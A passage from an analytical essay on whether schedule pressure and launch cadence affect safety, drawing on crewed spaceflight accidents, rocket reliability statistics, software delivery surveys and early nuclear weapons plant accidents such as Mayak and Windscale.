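| Apollo 1, January 1967 | Fire in a cabin full of pure oxygen | Similar fire in a test rig in 1966 | First crewed flight three weeks away; Moon landing by the end of 1969 |
| Soyuz 1, April 1967 | Main and reserve parachutes | Serious failures in uncrewed tests | Reported wish to fly before May Day |
| *Challenger*, January 1986 | Booster seal in cold weather | Damaged seals on earlier flights; engineers' objection the night before | Plan for 24 flights a year by 1990 |
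| *Columbia*, February 2003 | Left wing, holed by foam | Foam strikes on earlier flights | Space station module due to launch on February 19, 2004 |

Successful flights had deadlines too, so a deadline alone doesn't show that schedule pressure caused an accident. Better evidence would be a record of someone dropping a test, overruling an objection or leaving a fault unrepaired to meet a deadline. There is evidence close to this for all four accidents, but people still disagree about how much the deadlines mattered.

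### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The three Apollo 1 astronauts died in a fire on the launch pad during a countdown rehearsal. The fire, probably electrical, spread within seconds because the cabin held pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. NASA had a report on an earlier fire, in 1966, but only people with security clearance could read it, according to *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* (Barth, Lilley and colleagues, 2020). According to *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019), the program manager, Joseph Shea, had dismissed the idea of a cabin fire unless there was a spark or an astronaut brought cigarettes aboard.

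Schedule pressure did play some part in the Apollo 1 fire. The manufacturer shipped the capsule to Florida with too much work unfinished. Three weeks before launch, the crew had still not practiced an emergency escape, so they asked for a drill at the end of the launch rehearsal. Barth and colleagues note that the rehearsal itself did not require closed and locked hatches, so the late drill may help explain why the crew were locked in. On the Monday after the fire, the flight director Gene Kranz told his team, "We were too gung ho about the schedule."

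A later launch date would probably have given the crew time for a separate drill and the workers time to finish the capsule. It is less clear that anyone would have used the time to reconsider the pure oxygen, which NASA had used throughout its two earlier crewed programs, Mercury and Gemini.

The Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died three months later when Soyuz 1's main parachute stuck in its container and the reserve also failed. Workers had apparently damaged the container while baking the capsule's heat protection, and no rule required anyone to inspect it afterwards. This explanation comes largely from engineers' later accounts, such as Boris Chertok's memoirs.

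Of the four cases, Soyuz 1 most clearly shows a program skipping a precaution. All three earlier uncrewed attempts had gone badly. One capsule self-destructed during its return, one rocket exploded on the pad, and the third capsule came back with a hole in its heat shield. The program still planned an ambitious first crewed mission, in which Komarov would dock with a second ship and bring home two of its crew. Another uncrewed flight might well have exposed the parachute fault without killing anyone.

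It is harder to show why Soviet officials went ahead with Soyuz 1. Popular accounts describe leaders who wanted a success before May Day and engineers who had listed 203 faults. Much of that story rests on the recollections of one former KGB officer, and the historian Asif Siddiqi has questioned it.

### *Challenger*

*Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joint, and cold made them stiff. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature they had experience with. The forecast was much colder. NASA managers challenged the engineers' reasoning, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and NASA launched.

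The objection and the decision to overrule it are well documented, but investigators disagreed about the motive. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed, concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. It found no outside pressure on NASA to launch that day, but it did find that NASA's attempt to go from nine flights in 1985 to 24 a year was straining the supply of spare parts and the time for crew training. Later in 1986, the House science committee went further, concluding that the drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches, but it put most of the blame on years of poor technical decisions.

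Vaughan, who introduced the term normalization of deviance, argued that managers followed NASA's usual rules that night, and she rejected the popular story that they knowingly risked lives to keep a schedule. Under those rules, engineers needed solid data to stop a launch, and in her account Thiokol's data on temperature were weak. The flight rate had helped to shape the rules over the years.

Jones thinks investigators concentrated too much on the last decisions before each Shuttle accident. He blames the design, which put the crew beside the fuel tank and gave them no means of escape. A contractor had found that solid-fuel boosters failed about 1 time in 40, but the NASA office sponsoring the study chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Jones estimates that the Shuttle's design carried a risk of roughly 1 in 100 per flight. If that is right, NASA had about a 74 percent chance of losing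 at least one Shuttle in 135 flights, even if its managers had never rushed.

But an average risk of 1 in 100 cannot explain why the first loss came on the coldest launch. Jones's own history also suggests that the schedule played a part, since NASA won support for the Shuttle partly by promising an impossible number of flights, at first sixty a year.

The months before the launch may provide better evidence of schedule pressure than the night before. Engineers began work on a better joint in 1985, while NASA kept flying with the old one. After the accident, NASA stopped flying for 32 months and redesigned the joint.

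### *Columbia*

A piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered the hole when the Shuttle returned sixteen days later. On another flight, in October 2002, foam from the same part of the fuel tank had hit a booster. NASA asked for an analysis but kept flying, and let the due date slip until after *Columbia*'s mission.

The Columbia accident happened under the most explicit deadline. NASA had promised to launch the module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. Treating the October foam strike as a serious anomaly could have delayed the flights that had to come before it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the date had influenced many decisions before Columbia's launch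 and might subtly have affected how managers handled the foam. In a passage that Jones quotes, the board lists schedule pressure as an organizational cause, along with tight resources, reliance on past success and barriers to communication.

The deadline explains less about what happened during the flight. Engineers who had seen the launch film wanted satellite images of the wing, and managers cancelled the request. The crew were already in orbit, and there were two weeks in which to take the images. Managers' long familiarity with foam damage seems to explain the decision better.

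The board thought a rescue would have been difficult but possible, whereas The Space Review's *Déjà vu all over again* argues that images could not have saved the crew, because NASA could not have prepared a second Shuttle in time. Workers were already preparing *Atlantis* for a March launch. The crew's best chance would have been for them to work around the clock, in one of the fastest launch preparations NASA had ever attempted. They might then have had *Atlantis* ready by about February 10, a few days before the air in *Columbia* became unbreathable.

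### A study of recurring causes

Barth and colleagues, working for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center and the NASA Safety Center, looked for causes that kept returning in different programs. They chose eight mishaps from test flights and early operations, so the study includes Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 but neither Shuttle loss. The other six were:

- the loss of a shield from the Skylab space station during its 1973 launch;
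- the deaths of three technicians in a nitrogen-filled compartment before the first Shuttle flight in 1981;
- a pressure wave that damaged the Shuttle on that flight;
- a fatal explosion at the company Scaled Composites in 2007;
- an injury during parachute testing for NASA's Ares 1-X rocket the same year;
- the fatal crash of the SpaceShipTwo rocket plane in 2014.

The team took causes from the investigations and sorted them into three groups. Organizational causes included leadership and training systems, and local causes included an individual's actions or the working environment. A middle group, including procedures and supervision, could belong to either. They counted 180 causes, from eight for the pressure wave to 34 for Apollo 1, and found 25 types that occurred more than once. These nine were the most frequent:

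| Type of cause | Times found | Mishaps affected, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak technical controls or risk management | 16 | 8 |
| Incomplete procedures | 12 | 7 |
| Problems in design and development, including testing | 10 | 6 |
| Inadequate inspection requirements | 9 | 6 |
| Failure to learn from earlier lessons | 7 | 6 |
| Inadequate schedule controls | 6 | 5 |
| Poor analysis or design of tasks | 5 | 5 |
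| Organizational design | 5 | 5 |
| Safety culture | 5 | 5 |

Five of the six schedule problems were overly optimistic or aggressive schedules. The sixth was poor coordination between two schedules at the launch site. In the SpaceShipTwo case, the time pressure was on government officials, who had 120 days to review the company's permit application.

Schedule problems make up only 3 percent of all the causes, but that figure probably understates their effect. If a tight deadline leads a team to drop a test, the study can count the missing test under design and development. The study's diagrams show schedule decisions reducing safety margins through other causes in this way. However, five out of eight is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 95 percent confidence interval for so few cases runs from about 24 to 91 percent, and the study did not examine successful first flights.

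Skylab's shield tore off during launch because of the way air flowed around it. Experienced engineers had missed the danger through six years of reviews and certifications, which suggests that more review may not prevent such failures.

### From the fire to Apollo 8

NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon in December 1968, less than two years after the Apollo 1 fire. The deadline for landing on the Moon had not changed, so NASA had more reason to hurry after the fire than before. NASA still flew eleven Apollo crews without losing anyone.

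NASA slowed work on the capsule after the crew died in it. In the 21 months before the next crewed flight, engineers replaced much of the flammable material, installed a hatch that opened quickly, and added nitrogen to the cabin air used on the launch pad. Jones writes that the way people worked also changed, and that anyone could challenge a design at any time.

Meanwhile, NASA continued work on the Saturn V rocket and saved time by testing all its stages together on the first flight, in November 1967, instead of adding them one by one. The second flight, in April 1968, had severe vibration and engine failures. Engineers fixed the faults and tested the fixes on the ground, and NASA put a crew on the third flight.

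NASA also changed the order of the missions. The lunar lander was late, so in August 1968 managers proposed sending Apollo 8 to the Moon without one instead of waiting. They made the final decision only after Apollo 7 tested the new capsule in Earth orbit that October. By then Apollo 8's rocket was already on the launch pad and Apollo 9's was in the assembly building, as Isaacman recalled in the October 2026 speech that Cowing published. Because NASA was preparing several vehicles at once, it could fly every couple of months though each took years to build. It could afford this because the government was spending far more on Apollo than it has on most programs since.

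Apollo 8 was still very risky. In 1970 an oxygen tank burst on Apollo 13, and the crew survived by using their lander as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 had no lander, so the same failure would almost certainly have killed its crew. Eleven flights without a death are compatible with a true risk as high as 24 percent per flight. Jones cites an early calculation by Apollo's planners that 30 astronauts would die before three came back from the Moon. NASA's administrator thought such numbers could do irreparable harm if they became public, and the agency stopped producing them.

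### Starliner's ten years

Boeing's Starliner carried its first crew a decade after the company won its contract. It had already flown twice without a crew, and both flights had shown serious faults. On the first, in 2019, a wrong clock setting made the capsule fire its thrusters far too often, and ten of them failed. In 2021, before the second flight, 13 of 24 valves stuck shut. When the capsule flew in 2022, three more thrusters failed.

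NASA and Boeing therefore had about two years to understand the thrusters before they put people aboard. Isaacman wrote in his letter to NASA staff that the inquiries into both flights had often stopped at the immediate cause, and had sometimes got even that wrong (quoted in NASASpaceflight, 2026). On the crewed flight in 2024, five thrusters shut down. According to the findings that SpaceQ lists, there were also leaks in seven of the capsule's eight helium manifolds, which supply the gas that pressurizes the propulsion system.

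Investigators found another flaw that dated from early in development. The propulsion system was supposed to be able to bring the capsule out of orbit even after two failures, but it could not. Nobody noticed until shortly before the crewed launch, even though years of delay had given people many chances to find the flaw.

The Starliner investigation blamed NASA's light supervision of Boeing, and Boeing's use of the propulsion system beyond the limits of its testing. Officials also badly wanted a second company that could carry astronauts in case SpaceX's capsule was out of service, and NASA acknowledged that this goal had influenced engineering decisions. Some witnesses described a belief that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Setting a later launch date would not have removed this pressure to fly.

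Money may have mattered too. NASA paid Boeing a fixed price of $4.2 billion, and Boeing had to absorb most of the extra costs, which exceeded $2 billion (*NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026). Under such a contract, further testing reduces the company's profit. But SpaceX also had a fixed-price contract, for only $2.6 billion, and began carrying crews in 2020.

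### The heat shield on Artemis II

Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, years behind schedule, and brought them home safely. Part of the delay came from a heat shield fault that NASA found on Artemis I, a similar trip without a crew in late 2022. The Orion capsule's heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away gradually during reentry, but on Artemis I pieces of char broke off in about 100 places. NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also reports that bolts between two parts of the spacecraft partly melted and that the power system had 24 faults, which NASA traced to radiation.

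Artemis I's heat shield was damaged but kept the capsule safe. AmericaSpace's *Artemis II Orion Heatshield Update* (2024) reports that Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, said the agency would not repeat its mistake from the years before *Challenger* and *Columbia* of treating a safe return as proof that damage did not matter. Engineers spent nearly two years finding the cause of the damage. The capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen out of it and dipped in again, and heat during this maneuver produced gas inside the shield's Avcoat material. Where the Avcoat was not porous enough for the gas to escape, pressure built up and cracked it, as Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis Program Hits Another Delay* explains.

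By then workers had already built the shield for Artemis II. NASA kept it and changed the flight path to a steeper descent that avoided the second dip. An independent team took part in the analysis, according to David, a columnist at Space.com. NASA planned to make later shields with more porous Avcoat. In December 2024 it postponed Artemis II to April 2026, partly because of the shield and partly to work on other systems in the capsule.

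The new path seems to have worked. NASA found fewer and smaller areas of char loss than on Artemis I, and the results matched its ground tests. This is a good example of a program using a delay to learn.

However, NASA did not test the new descent at full scale before using it with a crew. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who specialized in heat shields, publicly opposed flying with the existing one. Federal News Network reported in 2015 that NASA's safety advisers were worried the shield would get only one flight test before it carried a crew. One safe flight does not settle whether another uncrewed test was needed.

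### The first landing

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the Apollo 1 fire. It advises NASA but cannot stop a launch. In February 2026 it warned that Artemis III, then planned as a crewed Moon landing, was high risk because it attempted too many new things at once, including a new lander, new spacesuits, refueling in orbit and a landing near the south pole. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III* reports that the panel wanted to be sure schedule pressure would not override "prudent risk reduction".

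In NASA's published response, Isaacman welcomed the criticism. The same week, he changed Artemis III to a docking test. This pleased the panel but moved many of the untried steps to Artemis IV in 2028.

In October the panel said it would formally recommend that NASA re-examine that mission as well. One reason, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026), is that the landers need refueling in space with extremely cold propellants, which nobody has yet demonstrated. SpaceX plans to try this in early 2027 and to land without a crew late that year. NASA requires only one such landing, followed by an engine restart. It does not require the lander to take off and return to lunar orbit before astronauts depend on it to do so.

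NASA did not rehearse a takeoff from the Moon's surface before Apollo 11 either. But it had fired the Apollo lander's ascent engine in space on three earlier missions, two of them crewed, and the engine's propellants ignited on contact and did not need to be kept cold.

Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, said refueling one lander would take 22 launches. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that it would take six to eight. If each launch and transfer had a 98 percent chance of success, 22 in a row would succeed about 64 percent of the time, and seven in a row about 87 percent. SpaceX could replace a lost tanker, so these failures would mainly delay the mission. They would endanger the crew if NASA made up the lost time by cutting tests of the landing or takeoff.

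The panel also wants NASA to fly at a steady rate, so it agrees with part of Isaacman's case for frequent flights, but it disagrees with him about how much NASA should attempt on each one. It asked for a detailed plan for every test objective, including the landers' uncrewed flights, and suggested that NASA might need to change the mission's goals or even its basic design.

NASA gave no direct answer when it presented its plans the next day, but it kept the 2028 goal. Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026) reports that Isaacman acknowledged a range of challenges. He also said that China could put astronauts on the Moon within three years, and he wants to land before President Trump leaves office in January 2029. NASA will use tests to choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028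 moon landing* (2026). Having two candidates gives NASA some protection against delay, although Blue Origin's rocket exploded earlier in the year and Isaacman wanted a different rocket to launch the company's first lander.

Choosing a lander by testing it addresses part of the panel's concern only if the tests are demanding enough and NASA can move the date when one fails. If the uncrewed landing in late 2027 goes badly, NASA will have to decide whether to repeat it or keep the 2028 date.

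## Rockets: does frequent launching improve reliability?

In 2025 SpaceX launched its Falcon 9 rocket 165 times, about once every two days, without losing one. This record is consistent with Isaacman's view that flying often makes flight safer. But SpaceX has lost several of its much larger Starship rockets in test flights, and some rockets that flew rarely also have excellent records.

### How a high cadence could help

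Reliability growth is the engineering term for the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers find and fix its faults. Suppose a new rocket has ten hidden faults, each with a 2 percent chance of destroying the rocket on any flight, and engineers permanently fix each fault after it causes a loss. The first flight has about an 18 percent chance of failing. After 200 flights, the expected risk of failure on the next flight is about 0.35 percent. Completing those 200 flights would take forty years at five launches a year, but two years at 100 launches a year.

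In this example, both organizations lose nearly ten rockets. Recovering hardware could prevent most of these losses. If each fault also had an 8 percent chance per flight of leaving visible damage on a recovered rocket, engineers would find four out of five faults before a loss, and each organization would lose about two rockets.

SpaceX has landed Falcon boosters, the large first stages, in 680 of 693 attempts, and has flown one booster 37 times. It does not recover the upper stage, where all three of Falcon 9's total losses began. A strut broke in 2015, a helium tank failed on the launch pad in 2016, and oxygen leaked in 2024. This fits the idea that inspecting recovered stages helps, although three cases are very few.

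Frequent launches also keep people in practice. *Approaches to lowering the cost of large space telescopes* (2023) notes that small space missions often fail, but succeed much more often once a team has launched several. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, reached orbit on its fourth attempt.

### Falcon 9 and Atlas V

By November 30, 2026, SpaceX had launched the Falcon 9 family, which includes the larger Falcon Heavy, 721 times. Two flights failed completely. Another delivered its main cargo but left a small satellite in the wrong orbit. The 2016 explosion came before a ground test, so it is not among the 721.

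Atlas V is a good comparison because it launches infrequently. It belongs to United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture that Boeing and Lockheed Martin formed in 2006. Atlas V flew 110 times between 2002 and July 2026, an average of fewer than five times a year. It never lost a payload, though in 2007 it left one in a lower orbit than planned. ULA's new rocket, Vulcan, has flown five times.

| Rocket | Flights | Total losses in flight | Loss rate | 95% interval |
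|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 family | 721 | 2 | 0.28% | 0.03% to 1.0% |
| Falcon 9, current version only | 651 | 1 | 0.15% | 0.004% to 0.85% |
| Atlas V | 110 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 3.3% |
| Vulcan | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |

These figures do not show that Falcon 9 is more reliable than Atlas V. If Atlas V had the Falcon family's loss rate, it would still have had a 74 percent chance of flying 110 times without a loss. Atlas V also did better over the same number of flights. The Falcon family's first 110 included one total loss and one partial failure, and the pad explosion happened in the same period.

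Falcon 9's record improved as SpaceX launched it more often. It has had four failures, counting the pad explosion and the partial failure. Three of them came before 2020, by which time the family had made only 80 of its 721 flights. If the failures had been spread randomly across those flights, the chance of at least three coming so early would be about 0.5 percent. More frequent launching is only one possible reason for the improvement, because SpaceX also introduced an improved version in 2018 and has flown it ever since.

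Reliability can also lead to frequent launches, since customers avoid rockets that fail. Booster nozzles malfunctioned on Vulcan's second and fourth flights, and the US Space Force moved several launches to SpaceX (Smith 2026, *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails*). The malfunctions were more than a year apart, whereas a company launching every two days would have found out within a week whether its first fix had worked. On November 15, 2026, Vulcan's boosters seemed to work, but the customer lost 40 satellites because of another fault ten minutes into the flight. It was ULA's first total failure in its twenty years.

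Many launches do not guarantee a reliable rocket, either. Russia's Proton has flown 431 times since 1965, and 48 of those flights, about 11 percent, failed wholly or partly. One Proton crashed in 2013, 48 years after the rocket's first flight, because workers had installed sensors upside down. The Soviet Union launched another rocket, Soyuz-U, 47 times in 1979, and two of those launches, about 4 percent, failed.

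### Updating an estimate after each flight

Bayesian statistics offers a way to revise an estimate of risk as flights accumulate. An engineer starts with a guess and decides how many flights' worth of evidence it deserves. Suppose the guess for a new rocket is a 10 percent chance of failure, and it counts as much as ten earlier flights with one loss. Then:

estimated chance of failure = (1 + losses) / (10 + flights)

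Vulcan's first four flights all delivered their payloads, so the estimated chance of failure would have fallen from 10 percent to 7.1 percent. The loss on the fifth flight would have raised it to 2/15, or 13.3 percent. Vulcan would then need 13 successes in a row to bring it back to 7.1 percent. At ULA's pace so far, that would take more than seven years, while SpaceX launches 13 Falcons in about a month.

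The same formula gives 3/731, or 0.4 percent, for the Falcon family and 1/120, or 0.8 percent, for Atlas V. Falcon's figure is lower despite its two losses because it has flown many more times. On these assumptions, there is still about a 36 percent chance that Atlas V is the more reliable rocket.

The formula counts every flight equally, including flights of older versions whose faults engineers have since fixed. It also assumes that the true risk stays constant, so it measures what observers know about a rocket and does not measure whether the engineers are learning.

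### Do organizations learn more from failure?

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai looked for such learning in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). They used more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, over 400 of which failed. Their statistical model, a logistic regression, estimates how the odds that a launch fails change with the organization's past successes and past failures. In simplified form:

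log odds of failure = a + b × past successes + c × past failures + other factors

If c is negative, organizations with more past failures are less likely to fail next time. Madsen and Desai found that failures reduced later risk more than successes did. Their model also gave older experience less weight. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, after one year organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, lessons lose half their value in about six years if they came from a failure and about eight months if they came from a success.

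If that is right, an organization that launches rarely loses most of the benefit of each success before the next flight. Artemis II flew more than three years after Artemis I, long enough for about 97 percent of the benefit to disappear. This would support Isaacman's complaint about lost muscle memory, although the model describes an average over many organizations, not NASA specifically.

The finding is in doubt. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) applied the field's usual method to artificial data in which nobody learned anything, and the method still produced strong evidence of learning from failure. The committee that gave the paper an award in 2026 called the problem "a fundamental methodological flaw" (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*).

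Such an error can arise when an organization launches 20 times and fails once, by pure chance, on the eighth launch. It failed in one of the eight launches up to and including that one, and in none of the twelve afterwards. The organization seems to have learned, but the same pattern would appear wherever the single failure fell, because the failure is always counted in the "before" group.

Bennett and Snyder did not show that launch organizations fail to learn. Researchers could check Madsen and Desai's result by rerunning the model on randomly shuffled launch outcomes. If the shuffled data produced an equally strong effect, the original result would be weak evidence. Until someone does this, the claim that organizations learn more from failures than from successes is plausible but poorly supported.

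### Starship's test flights

A loss on a test flight without a crew is different from the loss of a customer's satellite, because the developer has accepted in advance that it may lose the rocket. For this reason the Falcon 9 figures leave out Starship, SpaceX's giant two-stage rocket, which flew 15 times between April 2023 and November 2026. These were its main losses:

| Flight | Loss | Fault | Result of the next flight |
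|---|---|---|---|
| 1, April 2023 | Whole rocket | Engines failed and steering was lost | Stages separated |
| 2, November 2023 | Both stages | Booster engines shut down; fire on the ship | Ship reached its planned path |
| 3, March 2024 | Both stages, on return | Booster engines did not relight; ship rolled out of control | Both stages splashed down under control |
| 7, January 2025 | Ship | Propellant leak | Ship lost during the same phase |
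| 8, March 2025 | Ship | Engine failure and fire | Ship finished its climb, then lost control |
| 9, May 2025 | Both stages | Booster broke up on descent; ship leaked fuel | Both stages splashed down under control |
| 12 and 13, May and July 2026 | Boosters, on landing | Too few engines lit | Booster splashed down under control |

Most losses led to progress within a flight or two. In September 2026 Starship reached orbit for the first time, and in November the launch tower's mechanical arms caught a returning ship. But progress was not steady. After four flights in a row that met their main goals, SpaceX introduced a new version and lost the ship on each of that version's first three flights. A redesign can create new faults, so experience with an old version is only partly useful for the next. SpaceX also launched far less often than it had hoped. In late 2024 a senior manager spoke of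 up to 25 launches in 2025, but SpaceX made five.

Counting successes is difficult because SpaceX sets the goals. It called Starship's first flight a success because the rocket cleared the pad, although the rocket then spun out of control and stayed in one piece for 40 seconds after its destruct system fired. The engines also broke up the concrete under the pad and scattered debris over the surrounding land. SpaceX installed a water system to protect the pad before flying again.

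The losses in January and March 2025 put more people at risk, including airline passengers who had not agreed to take part in a test. After the first, debris fell near the Turks and Caicos Islands, and air traffic controllers had to divert airliners. The second disrupted about 240 flights, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates commercial launches. The second launch came seven weeks after the first, and the FAA had allowed it before the investigation of the first loss was complete. SpaceX traced the two losses to different faults, so a longer pause might not have prevented the second.

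SpaceX has been more careful on some recent flights. It cut the September 2026 mission short after an engine shut down early. In November, it would return the ship to Texas only if controllers had checked the systems needed for descent and landing, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026). The booster did not have enough fuel to return safely, so SpaceX sent it into the sea.

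### The Soviet N1

The Soviet Union also tried to perfect a giant rocket by flying it. The N1, designed to send cosmonauts to the Moon, had 30 engines in its first stage. It flew four times without a crew between 1969 and 1972, and each flight failed before the first stage had finished firing. On the second flight the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad, and almost two years passed before the third.

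The program had saved time and money by not building a stand for firing the complete first stage on the ground. The engines could not be reused after a test firing, so workers fired two from each batch of six and installed the other four untested. If one engine in twenty had a defect that a firing would have revealed, a rocket with 30 untested engines would have had about a 79 percent chance of carrying at least one defective engine. Even if every engine was sound, nobody could see before launch how 30 of them would shake, heat and disturb one another.

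NASA fired every Saturn V first stage on a test stand before launch. SpaceX test-fires Starship's engines, then fires a booster's engines together on the pad. Ground tests destroyed one Starship upper stage in 2025 and wrecked a booster that SpaceX had planned to fly in 2026. If those faults had first appeared in flight, they could have endangered people far from the launch site.

Weak ground testing is probably the main reason the N1 did worse, but the program was also short of money and stopped after four flights. When Soviet leaders cancelled it in 1974, engineers were preparing another N1 with improved engines that they could test and then fly. Some of them believed it would have worked.

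### New Glenn's explosion

A ground test can still destroy a rocket. In May 2026, Blue Origin's large New Glenn rocket exploded on its Florida launch pad during an engine firing before launch. Blue Origin traced the accident to the main oxygen valve on one of the booster's seven engines, according to Aviation Week's *Blue Origin Traces New Glenn Accident To Engine Oxygen Valve* (2026). The company announced this about two months after the explosion and said it would have a fix ready by the end of August, according to Phelan's *We May Finally Know Why New Glenn Exploded on the Launch Pad* (2026). The valve finding does not explain why earlier tests and inspections missed the problem.

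The damaged pad also had to be repaired, which Isaacman expected to "take some serious time" (Hughes 2026, *While Blue Origin Is Hopeful New Glenn Will Fly Again This Year*). In August Blue Origin was aiming to fly again by the end of the year (WFTV 2026, *Blue Origin identifies cause of May New Glenn rocket explosion*). It was also reconsidering the date of its first Moon mission. When Falcon 9 exploded on its pad in 2016, SpaceX had another pad in California and was flying again within five months. Blue Origin announced in October that it would add pads in Florida and launch much more often. Spare pads would reduce the disruption from another such accident, but they might not make one less likely.

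### What software surveys add

Software teams release new versions far more often than anyone launches rockets. For more than a decade, DORA, a research program that Google now runs, has surveyed people who work on software. It measures speed by how often a team deploys new code (puts it into use) and how long a change takes to reach users. Its main measures of stability have been the share of deployments that cause a failure needing immediate repair and the time a team takes to recover.

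In DORA's 2024 report on software teams, the fastest group deployed several times a day, had a failure rate of about 5 percent, and recovered in under an hour. The slowest group deployed between once a month and once every six months, had a 40 percent failure rate, and took at least a week to recover. The groups in between did not follow this pattern, as the second-fastest group had a 20 percent failure rate, twice that of the next-slower group.

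DORA relies on what people report about their own teams, and skilled teams may be both faster and more stable without either causing the other. The 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 responses, replaced the ranking with seven team profiles. It found that teams using more AI delivered software faster but less stably.

The larger difficulty in applying these surveys to rockets is that software teams can usually undo a mistake, while nobody can call back a rocket after liftoff. A software team can release a change to 1 percent of its users and withdraw it after ten minutes. A fault that reached every user for a whole day would cause 14,400 times as much disruption. Because so little is at stake in each small release, the team can tolerate many failures.

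Another lesson from software may apply better to rockets. Teams that release software frequently tend to change only a little each time, so when something breaks, there are few possible causes to check. SpaceX has kept Falcon 9's basic design stable since 2018, whereas the Starship version that failed three times in a row introduced many changes at once.

### When learning by failure works

The organizational researcher Sim Sitkin argued in 1992 that organizations should seek small losses, because they draw attention to a problem without doing great damage. Madsen has given similar advice, according to Morgan, in *Learning From Failed Attempts*. The rocket cases suggest when this advice is likely to work.

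Engineers can learn from a failure only if they can see what failed. SpaceX receives data and video throughout a Starship flight, and on the November flight three of the satellites it released carried cameras to inspect the ship's heat shield, according to Cosmic Log's *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch* (2026). NASA's Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators could identify only a probable cause of its loss.

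A failure also has to do limited harm, both to the developer and to everyone else. SpaceX can lose an empty Starship over the ocean and build another. It cannot accept losing a lander with astronauts aboard, so it has to find the serious faults before the first crewed landing. Limiting the harm takes preparation, such as closing airspace, moving people away and keeping a spare pad.

Finally, engineers need time to correct the fault before they fly again, and frequent launches can leave them too little. Suppose a company launches a rocket every week, and a fault that destroys one in ten takes eight weeks to find and fix. If the company keeps launching in the meantime, it will make seven more flights before the fix is ready, with a 52 percent chance of losing at least one more rocket. After Falcon 9's failure in July 2024, SpaceX stopped launching it for about two weeks, enough time for five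 or six flights at that year's pace.

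## Nuclear weapons plants: production targets, shutdowns and accidents

A plant that handles plutonium can't learn from losses the way SpaceX does with Starship, because a single accident may contaminate land for decades. The schedule pressure on its managers also doesn't ease as it does after a launch, because they usually have a quantity to produce each year.

Nuclear weapons plants have worked both very fast and very slowly. From the 1940s to the 1960s, the American, Soviet and British governments wanted as much plutonium as possible, as soon as possible. Since the Cold War ended, American plants have made very few weapon parts, and the country's most important plutonium building stopped most of its work for years because of safety problems.

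### Mayak and Windscale

The Soviet Union built Mayak, in the southern Urals, to make plutonium for its first bomb, and started the first reactor there in 1948. At first the plant discharged radioactive waste into the Techa, a river that villagers drank from. Later it kept the most dangerous liquid in steel tanks inside underground concrete vaults. The waste produced heat, so the tanks needed constant cooling. The cooling failed in one tank, the liquid dried out, and on September 29, 1957, the remaining salts exploded. About 20 million curies of radioactivity escaped. Most of it fell near the tank, but about a tenth drifted across the region, and the authorities eventually moved some 10,000 people.

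Production demand probably contributed to this accident through decisions made years earlier. Nobody was rushing work on the tank in September 1957, but Mayak's managers had always put plutonium production ahead of managing waste. The tank's designers had left little access for repairs, its instruments worked badly, and the plant had not restored the cooling. Hurry alone does not explain the explosion, because the United States built waste tanks at Hanford, in Washington State, under similar pressure, and dozens leaked but none exploded.

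The link is more direct at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England. Britain had built two air-cooled reactors there to make plutonium. By 1957 the government also wanted tritium for a hydrogen bomb, which it hoped to test before any international test ban. To raise output, managers trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans and loaded cartridges that held more of a flammable lithium-magnesium alloy.

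Neutrons left stored energy in the reactors' graphite, and operators had to release it periodically by carefully heating the core. They had lengthened the interval between these treatments, which let more energy build up. During a treatment in October 1957, the core seemed to be cooling too early, so they heated it again. Their instruments were in the wrong places to show that parts of it were already very hot. The core caught fire, and the government banned milk from about 500 square kilometers of farmland. Later researchers estimated that the fallout caused about 240 cancers.

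Investigators never settled whether a fuel can or one of the other cartridges burned first, so the changes made for production may have started the fire or only fed it. The reactors' designers had also known little about stored energy in graphite. More time before construction might have helped, but the British learned much of what they needed by running the reactors.

Filters added late in construction reduced the harm. The physicist John Cockcroft insisted on them when the chimneys were already going up, so builders had to install them at the top, at considerable trouble and expense. Colleagues called them Cockcroft's Folly until 1957, when the filters caught much of the radioactive dust.

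### Two fires at Rocky Flats

From 1952 to 1989, the Rocky Flats plant near Denver made pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons' first stages. Small pieces of plutonium can catch fire in air, so workers handled the metal in gloveboxes, which are sealed boxes with built-in gloves. In September 1957, plutonium ignited in a glovebox with plastic windows. The fire spread to the filters that were supposed to keep plutonium from reaching the outside air, and some escaped.

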